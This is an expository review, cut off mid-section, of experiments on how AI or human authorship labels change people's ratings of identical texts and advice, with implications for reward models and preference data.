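# Authorship labels: how stated AI or human origin changes the rating of an answer

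## Authorship labels and how their effects are measured

An authorship label is a statement, true or false, shown with an answer about who or what wrote it. The simplest way to test whether such labels matter is to randomly assign readers to two groups and have both rate the same answer, telling one group that a person wrote it and the other that an AI did. If the average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the label caused the difference, because nothing else varied. The change in a rating that the label causes while the text stays fixed is called the *source effect*. It is separate from any effect of the text's *true origin*, meaning who or what actually wrote it.

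Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, ran nearly this experiment. They gave 654 people in the United States the first part of a short story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had written it in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half the readers believed that Brown had written the story, and the researchers told the other half that ChatGPT had. Readers rated the story on an index of seven judgements, such as whether the narrator sounded authentic and whether the story deserved a place in a top literary journal. Those told that ChatGPT wrote it rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, which puts their average rating at roughly the 39th percentile of the other group's ratings.

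### Why a label-dependent rating is a problem

AI developers use ratings of this kind to train models or to rank them against each other. *Preference data* are records of which answers evaluators chose or how they scored them. Typically, an evaluator reads a question with two answers and picks the better one, and a developer collects many thousands of these choices.

People cannot rate every answer that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, called a *reward model*, on the preference data to predict how evaluators would rate an answer. It takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. In a common version, the predicted chance that an evaluator prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal numbers mean an even chance, and training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the recorded choices. Developers then train the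 language model to produce answers with a high *r*, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

A *model judge* is a language model used in place of a human evaluator. The developer gives it one answer or a pair, with instructions on what to look for, and it returns a score or a choice. Model judges are cheaper and faster than people, and developers use them to compare systems and produce more preference data.

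A rating is supposed to measure the answer. If the same answer gains half a point when its label changes, the rating partly measures the label, and anyone who compares two systems by their ratings may be comparing the systems' reputations. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) raise the possibility that when ratings are used in training, evaluators who favour what they believe is human writing will teach models to satisfy that bias.

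The obvious remedy is *blinded evaluation*, in which evaluators rate an answer without being told who or what wrote it, though they may still guess from the style. Blinding doesn't show how large the source effect is, and measuring that takes a different design.

### The crossed design

In a *crossed design*, researchers show texts of each true origin under each label, so that some of the labels are false. Suppose that raters score answers on a 7-point scale and the averages come out as follows (the numbers are invented):

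| | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| AI text | 5.6 | 5.1 |

In each row, the text stays the same and the AI label lowers its rating by 0.5. The columns show that the AI text rates 0.4 higher than the human text under either label. A study that used only true labels would have just two of the four cells, human text labeled as human (5.2) and AI text labeled as AI (5.1), and would find the AI text 0.1 lower. That difference is the AI text's advantage of 0.4 plus the label's effect of −0.5, but a reader could not separate the two effects using that study's data.

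In the example, the AI label lowers the ratings of both kinds of text by the same amount, but real labels may not. If the AI label lowered the rating of AI text by 0.8 and that of human text by only 0.5, label and origin would interact, and a single figure for "the source effect" would average two different effects.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had participants rate relationship advice from people and from GPT-4 on a 5-point scale, with both kinds of advice shown under human and AI labels. In the first experiment, human advice averaged 3.64 for overall quality under a human label and 3.52 under an AI label, while GPT-4's advice averaged 4.13 and 3.91. GPT-4's advice therefore led by 0.27 when both were labelled truthfully, compared with 0.49 when both carried the human label. The reduction in ratings under the AI label did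 not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance in that experiment, but it did in a second experiment with more prominent labels. There, the AI label lowered quality ratings by about 0.3, and the AI text led by about 0.6.

The source effect is more reliable than the AI text's lead, which depends heavily on which texts were in the study. Festor and colleagues used the 50 most human-seeming pieces of advice by people and the 50 most human-seeming by GPT-4, taken from a larger pool for which both the people and GPT-4 had been asked to sound human. A different selection could shrink or reverse the lead. The selection matters less for the source effect, because each text is compared with itself under different labels.

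According to the literature review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), studies of AI disclosure usually keep the items' true origin constant, mostly by using only human-made items. Such a study can estimate how the label changes ratings of human work. It can't show whether the label lowers ratings of AI work equally, or whether the label affects ratings more or less than the difference between the texts does.

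Researchers can also estimate the source effect without false labels if some raters see no label. In *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, Böhm, Jörling and colleagues (2023) showed about a thousand Americans advice on problems such as pandemic preparedness, written by human experts or by ChatGPT, and either named the true kind of author or left it out. On a 7-point scale, the AI author's rated competence fell from 5.35 without a label to 4.95 with one. The human expert's rose from 5.32 to 5.47, a change that the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The two changes add up to 0.55, which equals the source effect if each label would have changed the rating by the same amount on the other author's text. Only a crossed design, which requires false labels, can test that assumption.

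Unlabelled ratings also help show whether a gap between two labels is a penalty for AI or a bonus for people, and Böhm and colleagues could attribute theirs mainly to a penalty. But the unlabelled condition is not quite neutral, because readers make their own guesses about who wrote the text. In a study of unlabelled professional posts by Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, readers who were unsure about a post tended to assume a human author. Where readers do this, an unlabelled text is close to one with a human label, so almost any source effect will look like a penalty for AI. Results do not always fit this pattern. In *Know Your Author* (2026), an experiment on short fiction, the unlabelled stories had the lowest average rating (4.37, against 4.52 with an AI label and 4.72 with a human one), although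 the differences were within the range of chance.

### What else changes the measured effect

The measured effect of an authorship label can depend on whether each participant sees one kind of label or both. In *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less*, Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate the accuracy of real news headlines on a 4-point scale. Attributing the headlines to an AI reporter lowered ratings by 0.076 points when each participant saw only one kind of label, and by 0.145 points when each saw both. (The paper prints these as 7.6 and 14.5 "pp", meaning hundredths of a scale point, not percentage points.) The figures come from two experiments with different participants and partly different headlines, so the difference between them may not be due to the format alone. It is consistent, though, with an earlier finding by Jakesch, French and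 colleagues (2019), who reported that people mistrusted Airbnb hosts with AI-labelled profiles only when they thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. They called this the Replicant Effect. People may pay less attention to a label that never varies.

Showing answers side by side does not always make the label's effect larger. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), 1,641 participants rated three human-written texts one at a time, each under a different label, and then chose among all three. The labels produced small differences in satisfaction and no significant difference in the choices. Zhu and colleagues also asked for choices and found strong effects. The materials probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Zhu and colleagues paired two versions of the same paragraph or summary, which differed in little besides the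 label. The three texts in the 2024 experiment described different museums, disasters or health complaints, and participants mostly explained their choices by their own interests or by the detail in the text.

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) varied only the name for a decision-making system, using terms such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". The name changed how complex people thought the system was and how much they trusted it. The study was about automated decisions, but with written answers too, a result for the label "algorithm" may not hold for "AI".

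Readers have to interpret a label even when its wording is fixed. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, put the same AI label on headlines but gave different groups different definitions of it. Without a definition, the label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 0.10 on a 6-point scale. The drop was about the same, 0.08, when readers were told the label meant that AI had picked the topic and written the whole article. The effect disappeared when they were told it meant that a journalist had written the article and AI had only polished it. Readers seem to take "AI-generated" to mean that no person was involved.

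Still, there is only weak evidence that "written with AI help" is a safe label. In the 2024 experiment with three labels, "with AI assistance" lowered satisfaction about as much as "AI-generated" did. PsyPost, a psychology news site, also describes experiments in which readers judged a story just as harshly when told that a person had used AI as a tool to write it. The difference may lie in how much detail the label gives. Altay and Gilardi told their readers exactly who had done what, whereas a bare mention of assistance leaves unclear whether the person wrote anything.

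Labels can also carry information unrelated to AI. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reanalyses a poetry experiment in which the human label was the name of a known poet and the AI label was "an AI program". In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), the original labels were "AI-generated, written by GPT-4" and "Human-written" with the name of the French writer Raymond Queneau. A preference for the human label in such a study is partly a preference for a famous name. Böhm and colleagues tried to avoid this by using comparable labels, "human expert" and "knowledgeable artificial intelligence bot".

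The wording of a label has no effect on participants who don't take it in. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, 288 of 931 participants (31%) could not correctly recall what they had read about authorship. Inattention shrinks the measured effect. If 70 of 100 raters absorb the label and the other 30 rate as though it were absent, a source effect of 0.5 among the attentive becomes 0.35 overall. Excluding inattentive participants can also distort the result, because the label can influence who fails the check. After Festor and colleagues excluded them, 268 people remained in the AI-label group and only 155 in the group without a label, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. It is safer to keep these participants and then test whether excluding them changes the conclusions. Longoni and colleagues did this with the 18% who failed a similar check, and reported that the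 conclusions did not change.

Fewer studies check whether readers believe a label than whether they remember it. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a policy brief, describes one that did check belief, a survey of more than 1,500 people who read AI-written policy messages. The labels changed who readers thought the author was, so the finding that labels may not change persuasiveness is unlikely to be due to readers missing or disbelieving them.

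Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and adjust their answers to match, which psychologists call a demand effect. Some designs make guessing easy. The consent page of the poetry experiment described the study as being about perceptions of authorship. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers rated a text's author, learned what percentage of the text AI had generated or edited, answered the same questions again and then explained any changes. Comparing each reader's answers before and after disclosure removes a lot of noise, but few readers could have missed what the study was testing. Abel and Johnson, by contrast, told participants that their study was about how people engage with and value creative writing, and showed each participant only one label. Joos and colleagues, who used no labels, did not mention AI until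 participants had finished rating.

It is hard to say how much of a typical source effect comes from participants giving the answer they think researchers want. After the ratings, Altay and Gilardi asked participants what effect the labels would have. About 60% predicted that an AI label would make them less willing to share a headline, and a similar proportion predicted that it would make the headline seem less true. But in the main comparison of the first experiment, only perceived accuracy clearly fell, while the drop in willingness to share was too small to separate from chance. If participants had simply been rating headlines to match these predictions, both should have fallen.

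### The text, its author and what the evaluator does next

Studies of authorship labels measure at least three things, and often report them under one heading such as "trust" or "AI bias". An evaluator can rate the text, rate its author, or act on the text, for example by paying for it, sharing it, correcting it or following its advice. A label can change one of these without changing the others.

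Labels tend to change ratings of the author most. In the study by Böhm and colleagues, the AI label lowered ratings of the author's competence but had no detectable effect on ratings of the advice itself or on willingness to share it. According to one line in the paper's description of its procedure, participants in the labelled conditions judged the content before they knew the author, which would undermine this result. However, the rest of the design contradicts that line, which was most likely meant to describe the unlabelled conditions. The 2024 experiment with three labels had a similar result. Participants thought the creator was less qualified when AI was involved, but rated the texts as equally original, trustworthy and well presented.

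Longoni and colleagues found that the label affected trust in the reporter much more than the rated accuracy of the headlines. Trust in AI reporters was 0.73 points lower than trust in human reporters on a 5-point scale, or about 0.8 standard deviations. The effect on rated accuracy was about 0.07 standard deviations. Quoting only the trust figure would exaggerate the label's influence on how people judge the text roughly tenfold.

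The wording of a question can lead people to rate the author instead of the text. Festor and colleagues measured "emotional empathy" by asking whether the author seemed to experience similar emotions or situations to the person receiving the advice. This question is about the author's mind, so someone who has just been told that the author is a machine has good reason to answer no, whatever the quality of the prose. In their second experiment, the AI label lowered this rating from 3.41 to 3.08, although actual human and AI texts did not differ on it. For preference data, the relevant question is whether the answer is good, and an item about the author's sincerity or effort would by design let the label affect the rating.

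An authorship label can change how people rate a text without changing what they will give up to read it. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, the AI label lowered quality ratings of a story by 0.28 standard deviations. The researchers also broke off the story in the middle and asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to see the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. An amount was then drawn at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much got the ending for the drawn amount, so readers had nothing to gain from naming a false figure. The average offers under the two labels differed by 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes, which was within chance, and even readers who said they would pay more for human writing did not. Reading time was about 2% shorter under the AI label, also within chance.

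But these readers were already halfway through the story and probably wanted to know how it ended, whoever had written it. A label may matter more to someone who has not started reading. Böhm and colleagues asked people to choose between a human expert and an AI as their adviser before seeing the advice, and 23% picked the AI. The share rose to 32% among those who had read two earlier answers and then learned which came from the AI.

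A label can also affect both how people rate a text and what they do with it. In *Human or machine?*, an experiment in which participants evaluated and corrected translations, texts with an AI label scored 12.35 out of 15 for quality, against 13.67 for texts with a human label. Participants made an average of 7.48 corrections to the texts labelled as AI and 6.35 to those labelled as human. Correcting a sentence involves judging that something is wrong with it, so the label's effect on corrections is less surprising than its lack of effect on the price of a story's ending.

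## When people discount or favour advice from an algorithm

Psychologists were studying how people react to advice from machines long before chatbots existed. Most of their experiments used numerical forecasts and estimates, and the "algorithm" was usually a statistical model. *Algorithm aversion* means giving advice or work less weight because it comes, or seems to come, from an algorithm, and *algorithm appreciation* means giving it more. Experiments have found both, and much of the later research is about when each occurs.

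### Losing confidence after seeing mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to act as university admissions officers. Participants read details of real applicants to a business degree, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. In a practice round of 15 applicants, some participants saw how far off their own predictions were, some saw how far off the model's were, and some saw both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the applicant's actual rank.

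The model was more accurate than the participants who practised alongside it, with an average error of 23 percentiles compared with their 27. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. On a 5-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 2.5 to 2.6 in the groups that had seen its results and 3.0 to 3.2 in the groups that had not. People who saw only their own errors rated their confidence in themselves at 2.47, compared with 2.70 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

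The pattern also appeared when participants chose between the model's predictions and another person's, so it does not depend on pride in one's own work. It appeared again when participants predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, a task where the model's advantage was much larger and participants' errors were almost twice the model's. In the first airline experiment, with 410 people, the drop in choosing the model among those who had seen it win could have been due to chance, but the drop was clear in a repeat with 1,036 people.

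Disappointed expectations alone don't seem to explain why people lose confidence in a model after seeing it make mistakes. In the larger airline experiment, the control group expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it got 6. They also expected to get 17 right themselves, when people averaged about 2. Seeing results roughly halved both expectations, but only confidence in the model fell significantly. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people learn more from a model's mistakes than from a person's. Their participants also thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which would give them some reason to treat a model's error as a permanent flaw and a person's as a lapse.

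People may avoid algorithms partly because they can't change the output. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested this by varying how much participants could adjust a model's forecasts. In one experiment, participants predicted students' percentiles on a maths test and were told that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but 76% did when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a later experiment with about 800 people, the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. The model was chosen by 47% of participants who couldn't change its forecasts, 71% of those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles and 68% of those who could adjust them by up to 2. Those allowed 2 percentiles adjusted the forecasts by an average of 1.33.

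Letting people change a model's forecasts can make them more willing to use the model but reduce the benefit of using it. In the airline task, Dietvorst and colleagues let one group overrule 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount. As many people chose to use the model on these terms as when they could make only small adjustments, but the group's forecasts were no more accurate than those of people who could change nothing.

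### Weight of advice

A choice between two forecasters shows which one people prefer, but not how far either would move them. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used a finer measure. A participant makes a first estimate, sees some advice and then makes a final estimate. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

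Suppose the first estimate is 100, the advice is 140 and the final estimate is 120. The participant has moved 20 of a possible 40, so the weight is 0.5. The weight is 0 if the participant ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it. A participant who moved down to 90 would get −0.25, but Logg and colleagues record negative weights as 0 and weights above 1 as 1. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice.

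When advice comes from one randomly chosen person, averaging it with one's own estimate is generally the most accurate policy, so 0.5 is a rough standard for the weight it deserves. People typically give it a weight of only 0.30–0.35.

Logg and colleagues kept the advice the same and changed only its label, so their experiments measure a source effect, although on the use of advice and not on a rating. In the first, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, and everyone received the advice "163 pounds" (the true answer was 164). The researchers described this figure to some participants as the average guess of people in an earlier study, and to others as the output of an algorithm that had run calculations on those people's guesses. Both descriptions were true, since taking an average is a simple algorithm. Three more experiments used the same photograph or asked for other kinds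 of prediction:

| Task | Weight of advice, human label | Weight of advice, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Guessing weight, with one other participant as the human adviser | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Predicting a song's chart position | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting how someone would rate a possible date | 0.26 | 0.38 |

For someone whose first guess was 143 pounds, a weight of 0.45 on the advice gives a final guess of 152 pounds, and a weight of 0.30 gives 149. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the dating experiment. The researchers expected participants to give advice labelled as human 0.14 more weight, but participants gave advice labelled as algorithmic about 0.11 more.

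People can rely on an algorithm more than on a person and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, and the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34, when it should have been close to 1, and the person's advice a weight of 0.24, when it should have been 0.5. They therefore underused the algorithm's advice by a wider margin.

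The human advisers in these experiments were mostly ordinary study participants, and none had a title such as doctor or analyst. This probably favoured the algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people gave more weight to experts' forecasts than to algorithms'. A preference for "an algorithm" over "another participant" is therefore weak evidence of how people would treat an AI's answer next to a specialist's.

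### How the two findings fit together

In a 2015 study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people turn away from a model after seeing it err. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in that study who had not seen any results either preferred the model or were indifferent. Logg and colleagues gave their own participants no information about past accuracy, so their results are consistent with this. The two studies seem to conflict largely because later papers cite the 2015 study as proof of a general distrust of algorithms. Researchers also define aversion differently. According to *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, some, but not all, use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably the better option.

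Reading about an algorithm's errors may discourage people from using it, much as seeing it make them does. Logg and colleagues used the airline task and had people choose between their own estimate and an algorithm's, without giving accuracy figures, and 66% chose the algorithm. In the follow-up by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants doing the same task were told that the algorithm missed by 4.3 ranks on average, and 47% chose it. The experiments also differed in pay and in the number of forecasts, so this comparison is only suggestive.

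People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whose judgement it would replace. In the experiment by Logg and colleagues, 88% chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in both groups (3.80 and 3.72 on a 5-point scale), but participants were more confident in their own estimates (2.86) than in a stranger's (2.53). Some of what looks like distrust of machines is therefore overconfidence in one's own judgement. This overconfidence is less of a factor for an evaluator comparing two answers by others than for a writer deciding whether to accept an AI's rewrite of their own paragraph.

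Expertise reduces the use of advice from both people and algorithms. Logg and colleagues gave four estimation tasks to 301 members of the public and 70 professionals in US national security. As in the earlier experiments, the public gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals heavily discounted advice from either source, which isn't quite algorithm aversion. Discounting the algorithm's advice made their forecasts less accurate than the public's.

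Experts can also be selective about what they accept from a machine. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, a set of four studies of financial technology, found that investment experts trusted AI to use explicit knowledge but had less faith in its use of tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. Their acceptance depended on what the AI advised. An experienced evaluator might similarly trust an AI on a tax threshold but doubt it on whether a client will stay calm under pressure.

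### The kind of task and whose case it is

People seem more willing to trust an algorithm when a task looks like a matter of measurement. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, report that consumers often assume algorithms are less effective at tasks that people approach with intuition or emotion. The researchers ran four online experiments with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000, and also tested ways to change this assumption. Boston University's summary, *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, describes one test that used two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. One advertisement only offered the advice, while the other added that objective, quantifiable data are the best basis for choosing whom to date. More people clicked on the second. Castelo and colleagues also found that people used algorithms more for subjective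 tasks when the algorithms seemed to understand emotion more as a human does.

In the dating experiment by Logg and colleagues, people relied more on an algorithm for a question about attraction, but they were predicting a stranger's ratings on a scale from 1 to 100, not making decisions about their own love lives. When the question is about their own taste, people prefer friends to recommendation software for books, films and jokes, according to older research that Logg and colleagues review.

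A harder task can also make people rely more on an algorithm. In an experiment described in the University of Georgia's *People may trust computers more than advice from humans*, participants estimated the number of people in photographs. As the crowds grew, participants became more likely to follow an algorithm's suggestion than to count for themselves or follow other people's guesses. Most people expect a computer to count well, so the result may not extend to difficult tasks in general.

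In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less willing to use health care from an AI than from a human provider, and less willing to pay for it. They attribute this to *uniqueness neglect*, the concern that an AI will overlook what is particular about a patient. Several of their results support this explanation. Resistance was stronger among people who considered themselves more unusual. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a human doctor's decision.

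The strength of this resistance depends on the comparison. In three of the experiments, participants chose between two providers with stated success rates, on a 7-point scale where 4 meant no preference. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that whenever the AI had the better record, the average rating was between 4.64 and 5.97, so participants preferred the AI. The original paper had stressed that a more accurate AI gained less support than an equally accurate human would have against the same rival. Both descriptions fit the data. In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* (2020), Longoni and colleagues treat resistance as one consideration among several, which a better record can outweigh. The AI label made participants less favourable to a provider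 in these experiments, but the difference in accuracy had two to three times as large an effect.

### The 2025 meta-analysis

Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), published in *Psychological Bulletin*, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI for a decision only if it seems more capable than a person and the decision doesn't seem to require attention to an individual's circumstances, which they call personalisation. People favoured AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and favoured humans by 0.50 in all other cases combined.

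MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection and the sorting of large datasets as tasks for which people favour AI, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as ones for which they resist it. The supplement to the meta-analysis has separate averages for the four combinations. After the researchers removed eight outlying results, these were as follows (a positive number means a preference for AI):

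| | Personalisation seems unnecessary | Personalisation seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than people | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI does not seem more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

AI fared no worse when both conditions failed than when only one did. The effect also varies widely around the averages. For the favourable combination, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives an 80% prediction interval of −0.14 to 0.67, meaning that the effect in a new study would fall within that range four times out of five. So even where the account predicts appreciation, a new study could reasonably find mild aversion.

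The researchers tried replacing their two conditions with other descriptions of the task, and the results help to interpret the work by Castelo and colleagues. Thirteen coders rated how much logical reasoning and how much emotion each of 93 decisions involved. Logical reasoning did not predict appreciation. People still favoured humans by 0.20 for tasks that required a lot of logical reasoning and little personalisation. Emotion made little difference once perceived capability was taken into account. When AI seemed capable, the average preference was 0.07 for less emotional tasks and 0.18 for more emotional ones, neither distinguishable from zero. When AI did not seem capable, people favoured humans by about 0.5 in both cases. People may therefore favour algorithms for "objective" tasks mainly because they think algorithms are good at them. If so, the preference should shift as people's views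 of AI's abilities change.

Several other factors were associated with the size of the preference. Appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for software, and in countries with low unemployment. Aversion was stronger in countries with more education and internet use. Appreciation was also stronger when researchers measured attitudes instead of behaviour, and when each participant saw only a human or only an AI. This last result agrees with the headline experiments described earlier, in which the AI label had a larger negative effect when participants saw both kinds of label. These associations come from comparing studies that differ in many ways, so they do not show that changing any one factor would change the preference.

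In a second large meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found a mild average preference for humans, of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that consumers' resistance to AI depends heavily on context, is changing rapidly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Such an average mostly reflects which tasks researchers chose, so it is a poor predictor of preferences on any particular task.

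### From forecasts to written answers

A reader given only a number, such as "163 pounds", cannot see how it was reached and has little besides the label and their own guess to judge it by. A written answer contains reasons, facts and mistakes that a reader can examine, so the label should have less influence when the reader can judge the content. When the reader cannot, as with a confident answer on an unfamiliar point of law, the situation is closer to the forecasting experiments.

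The effect of seeing errors may carry over less well to ratings of written answers. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the correct value after every forecast, so participants could see every error the model made. People who rate written answers often get no such feedback, and an error can lower their confidence in an AI only if they notice it or someone points it out.

Older studies of written arguments found a preference for the machine. Logg and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, in which people working on logic problems agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system" than when the same argument came from a human. In a follow-up the next year, participants kept this preference even after seeing the system make a mistake. That result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that people abandon algorithms after seeing them err.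 A label such as "expert system" also implies competence, unlike "statistical model".

*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) comes closer to the way developers collect preference data. Participants in this online experiment evaluated answers to objective and subjective economics questions, with varying information about whether the answers came from a human or an algorithm. They did not systematically favour the human answers. In the study by Festor and colleagues, however, participants rated relationship advice lower when it had an AI label, as one would expect if people want such advice to fit their own circumstances. These results suggest that the personalisation condition may be useful for written answers too, but neither experiment set out to test it.

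Weight of advice does not apply directly to rating an essay, because the rater has usually made no first estimate for the essay to change. It would work if the advice were itself a rating. If an evaluator scores an answer 4 out of 10, sees that a model judge gave it 8 and settles on 6, the weight is again 0.5. Repeating this with the 8 attributed to a human colleague would show whether the evaluator defers more to the machine.

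The biggest uncertainty is how people who use chatbots every day respond to advice from an algorithm. The articles in the meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues date from 2022 or earlier, and the supplement lists only a handful about written text, mostly automated news. Regular users have seen chatbots make many mistakes, which might make them more averse, but they have also seen many good answers and may no longer expect perfection. Aversion was stronger in countries with more internet use, which is evidence against the idea that exposure to technology by itself increases trust. In the experiment with security professionals, people who said they were more familiar with algorithms gave less weight to advice from both humans and algorithms. These results are indirect evidence and don't settle the question, since neither comes from people who had spent months asking a chatbot questions and acting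 on its answers.

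## How an AI label changes ratings of the same text

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made AI-written advice, summaries and stories easy to obtain, and many researchers have since tested how an AI label changes ratings of such texts. The label usually lowers ratings, but the drop ranges from undetectable to large enough to reverse which of two texts most people prefer. In one experiment, the label may have raised ratings.

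### Choices between two texts

Experiments that ask people to choose between two answers most closely match how developers usually collect preference data. Zhu and colleagues ran a large one with three tasks and 200 source texts for each. The first task paired the human-written introduction to a Wikipedia article with an AI model's rephrasing, meant to make it more readable. The second paired short human and AI summaries of a news story. The third paired human and AI persuasive texts of about 250 words on topics such as whether social media should verify users' identities. The AI texts came from GPT-4o, Claude 2 and a small version of Llama 3.1.

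Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, chose the more readable paragraph, the clearer summary or the text that better supported the argument. Some saw no labels, some saw the correct labels ("Human Generated" and "AI Generated"), and some saw the labels swapped. The experiment produced 16,200 judgements.

Without labels, slightly under half of the choices went to the human text. Correct labels raised its share to between 61% and 65%, and swapped labels cut it to between 24% and 32%. The paper's abstract puts the preference for human labels at "over 30%", which is a relative increase. In the rephrasing task, for example, the human text's share rose from 48.8% to 64.8%, an increase of 16 percentage points, or about a third.

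The unlabelled condition is an imperfect baseline because the workers in it had to guess which text a person had written before they chose. Comparing correct with swapped labels avoids this problem, and the human text's share changed by 32 to 37 points between those two conditions.

*The human-authorship halo* used the same three conditions and found a smaller effect. Its 556 participants compared one of Queneau's retellings of an incident on a bus with GPT-4's version in the same style, such as a sonnet or Cockney speech, and chose the one that better matched that style. Swapping the labels changed how often they chose the human text by 14 percentage points. The famous name on the human label should, if anything, have made the effect larger.

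*Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It’s AI* (2025) found an even smaller effect with ordinary questions and answers. In the experiment, 846 people chose between a human answer and an AI answer to questions from the websites Quora and Stack Overflow, such as "What started WWII?" and how to undo a recent change in the programming tool Git. About half saw labels showing whether a human or an AI had written each answer. They chose the human answer 33% of the time, compared with 29% for those who saw no labels.

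| Study | Task | Human text chosen, no labels | Human text chosen, true labels | Human text chosen, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Rephrased paragraph | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Zhu and colleagues | News summary | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Persuasive text | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |
| *The human-authorship halo* | Passage in a set style | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% |
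| *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It’s AI* | Answers to popular questions | 29% | 33% | not tested |

The four-point difference in the question-and-answer experiment is also less certain than the paper suggests. The paper calculates standard errors by grouping participants by gender, but this method needs far more than two or three groups to be reliable. The 95% interval would be about 0.6 to 6.5 points if every choice were independent, but each person made several choices, so it is probably wider. The problem with the standard errors also affects the paper's finding that labels changed men's choices but not women's.

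The labels' effect on popular questions was small even allowing for the human answers' low starting share. In the rephrasing task, correct labels had the same effect as adding 0.66 to the human text's score, *r*, in the formula that reward models use to predict choices. The same increase would have raised the human answers' share on popular questions from 29% to about 44%.

A more likely explanation is that the label decides a choice only when the rater has no strong preference otherwise. Suppose a rater thinks two summaries both deserve 5 out of 7, and takes off 0.1 for an AI label. The scores barely differ, but the rater will pick the summary with the human label every time. If the summaries deserved 5 and 6, the label would never change the choice. The answers to popular questions differed in length and content, so many participants probably had a clear favourite whatever the label. A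 rephrased paragraph has much the same content as the original, so the label probably decided more of those choices.

The persuasive texts fit this explanation less well. The human and AI versions were written separately, not reworded from each other, yet swapping the labels had about as large an effect as it did on rephrased paragraphs. Part of the reason may be that workers in a hurry found it convenient to pick whichever text was labeled human. Workers earned 42 to 60 cents per task, and the study accepted anyone with an approval rate above 80% on earlier work, a low threshold chosen to get a more varied group.

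### Advice and information

Most other experiments show each participant one label and ask for ratings. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) used four exchanges in which a member of the public asked about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux. ChatGPT drafted the answers, and a doctor edited and checked them. The researchers attributed the same answers to a human doctor, an AI chatbot or both.

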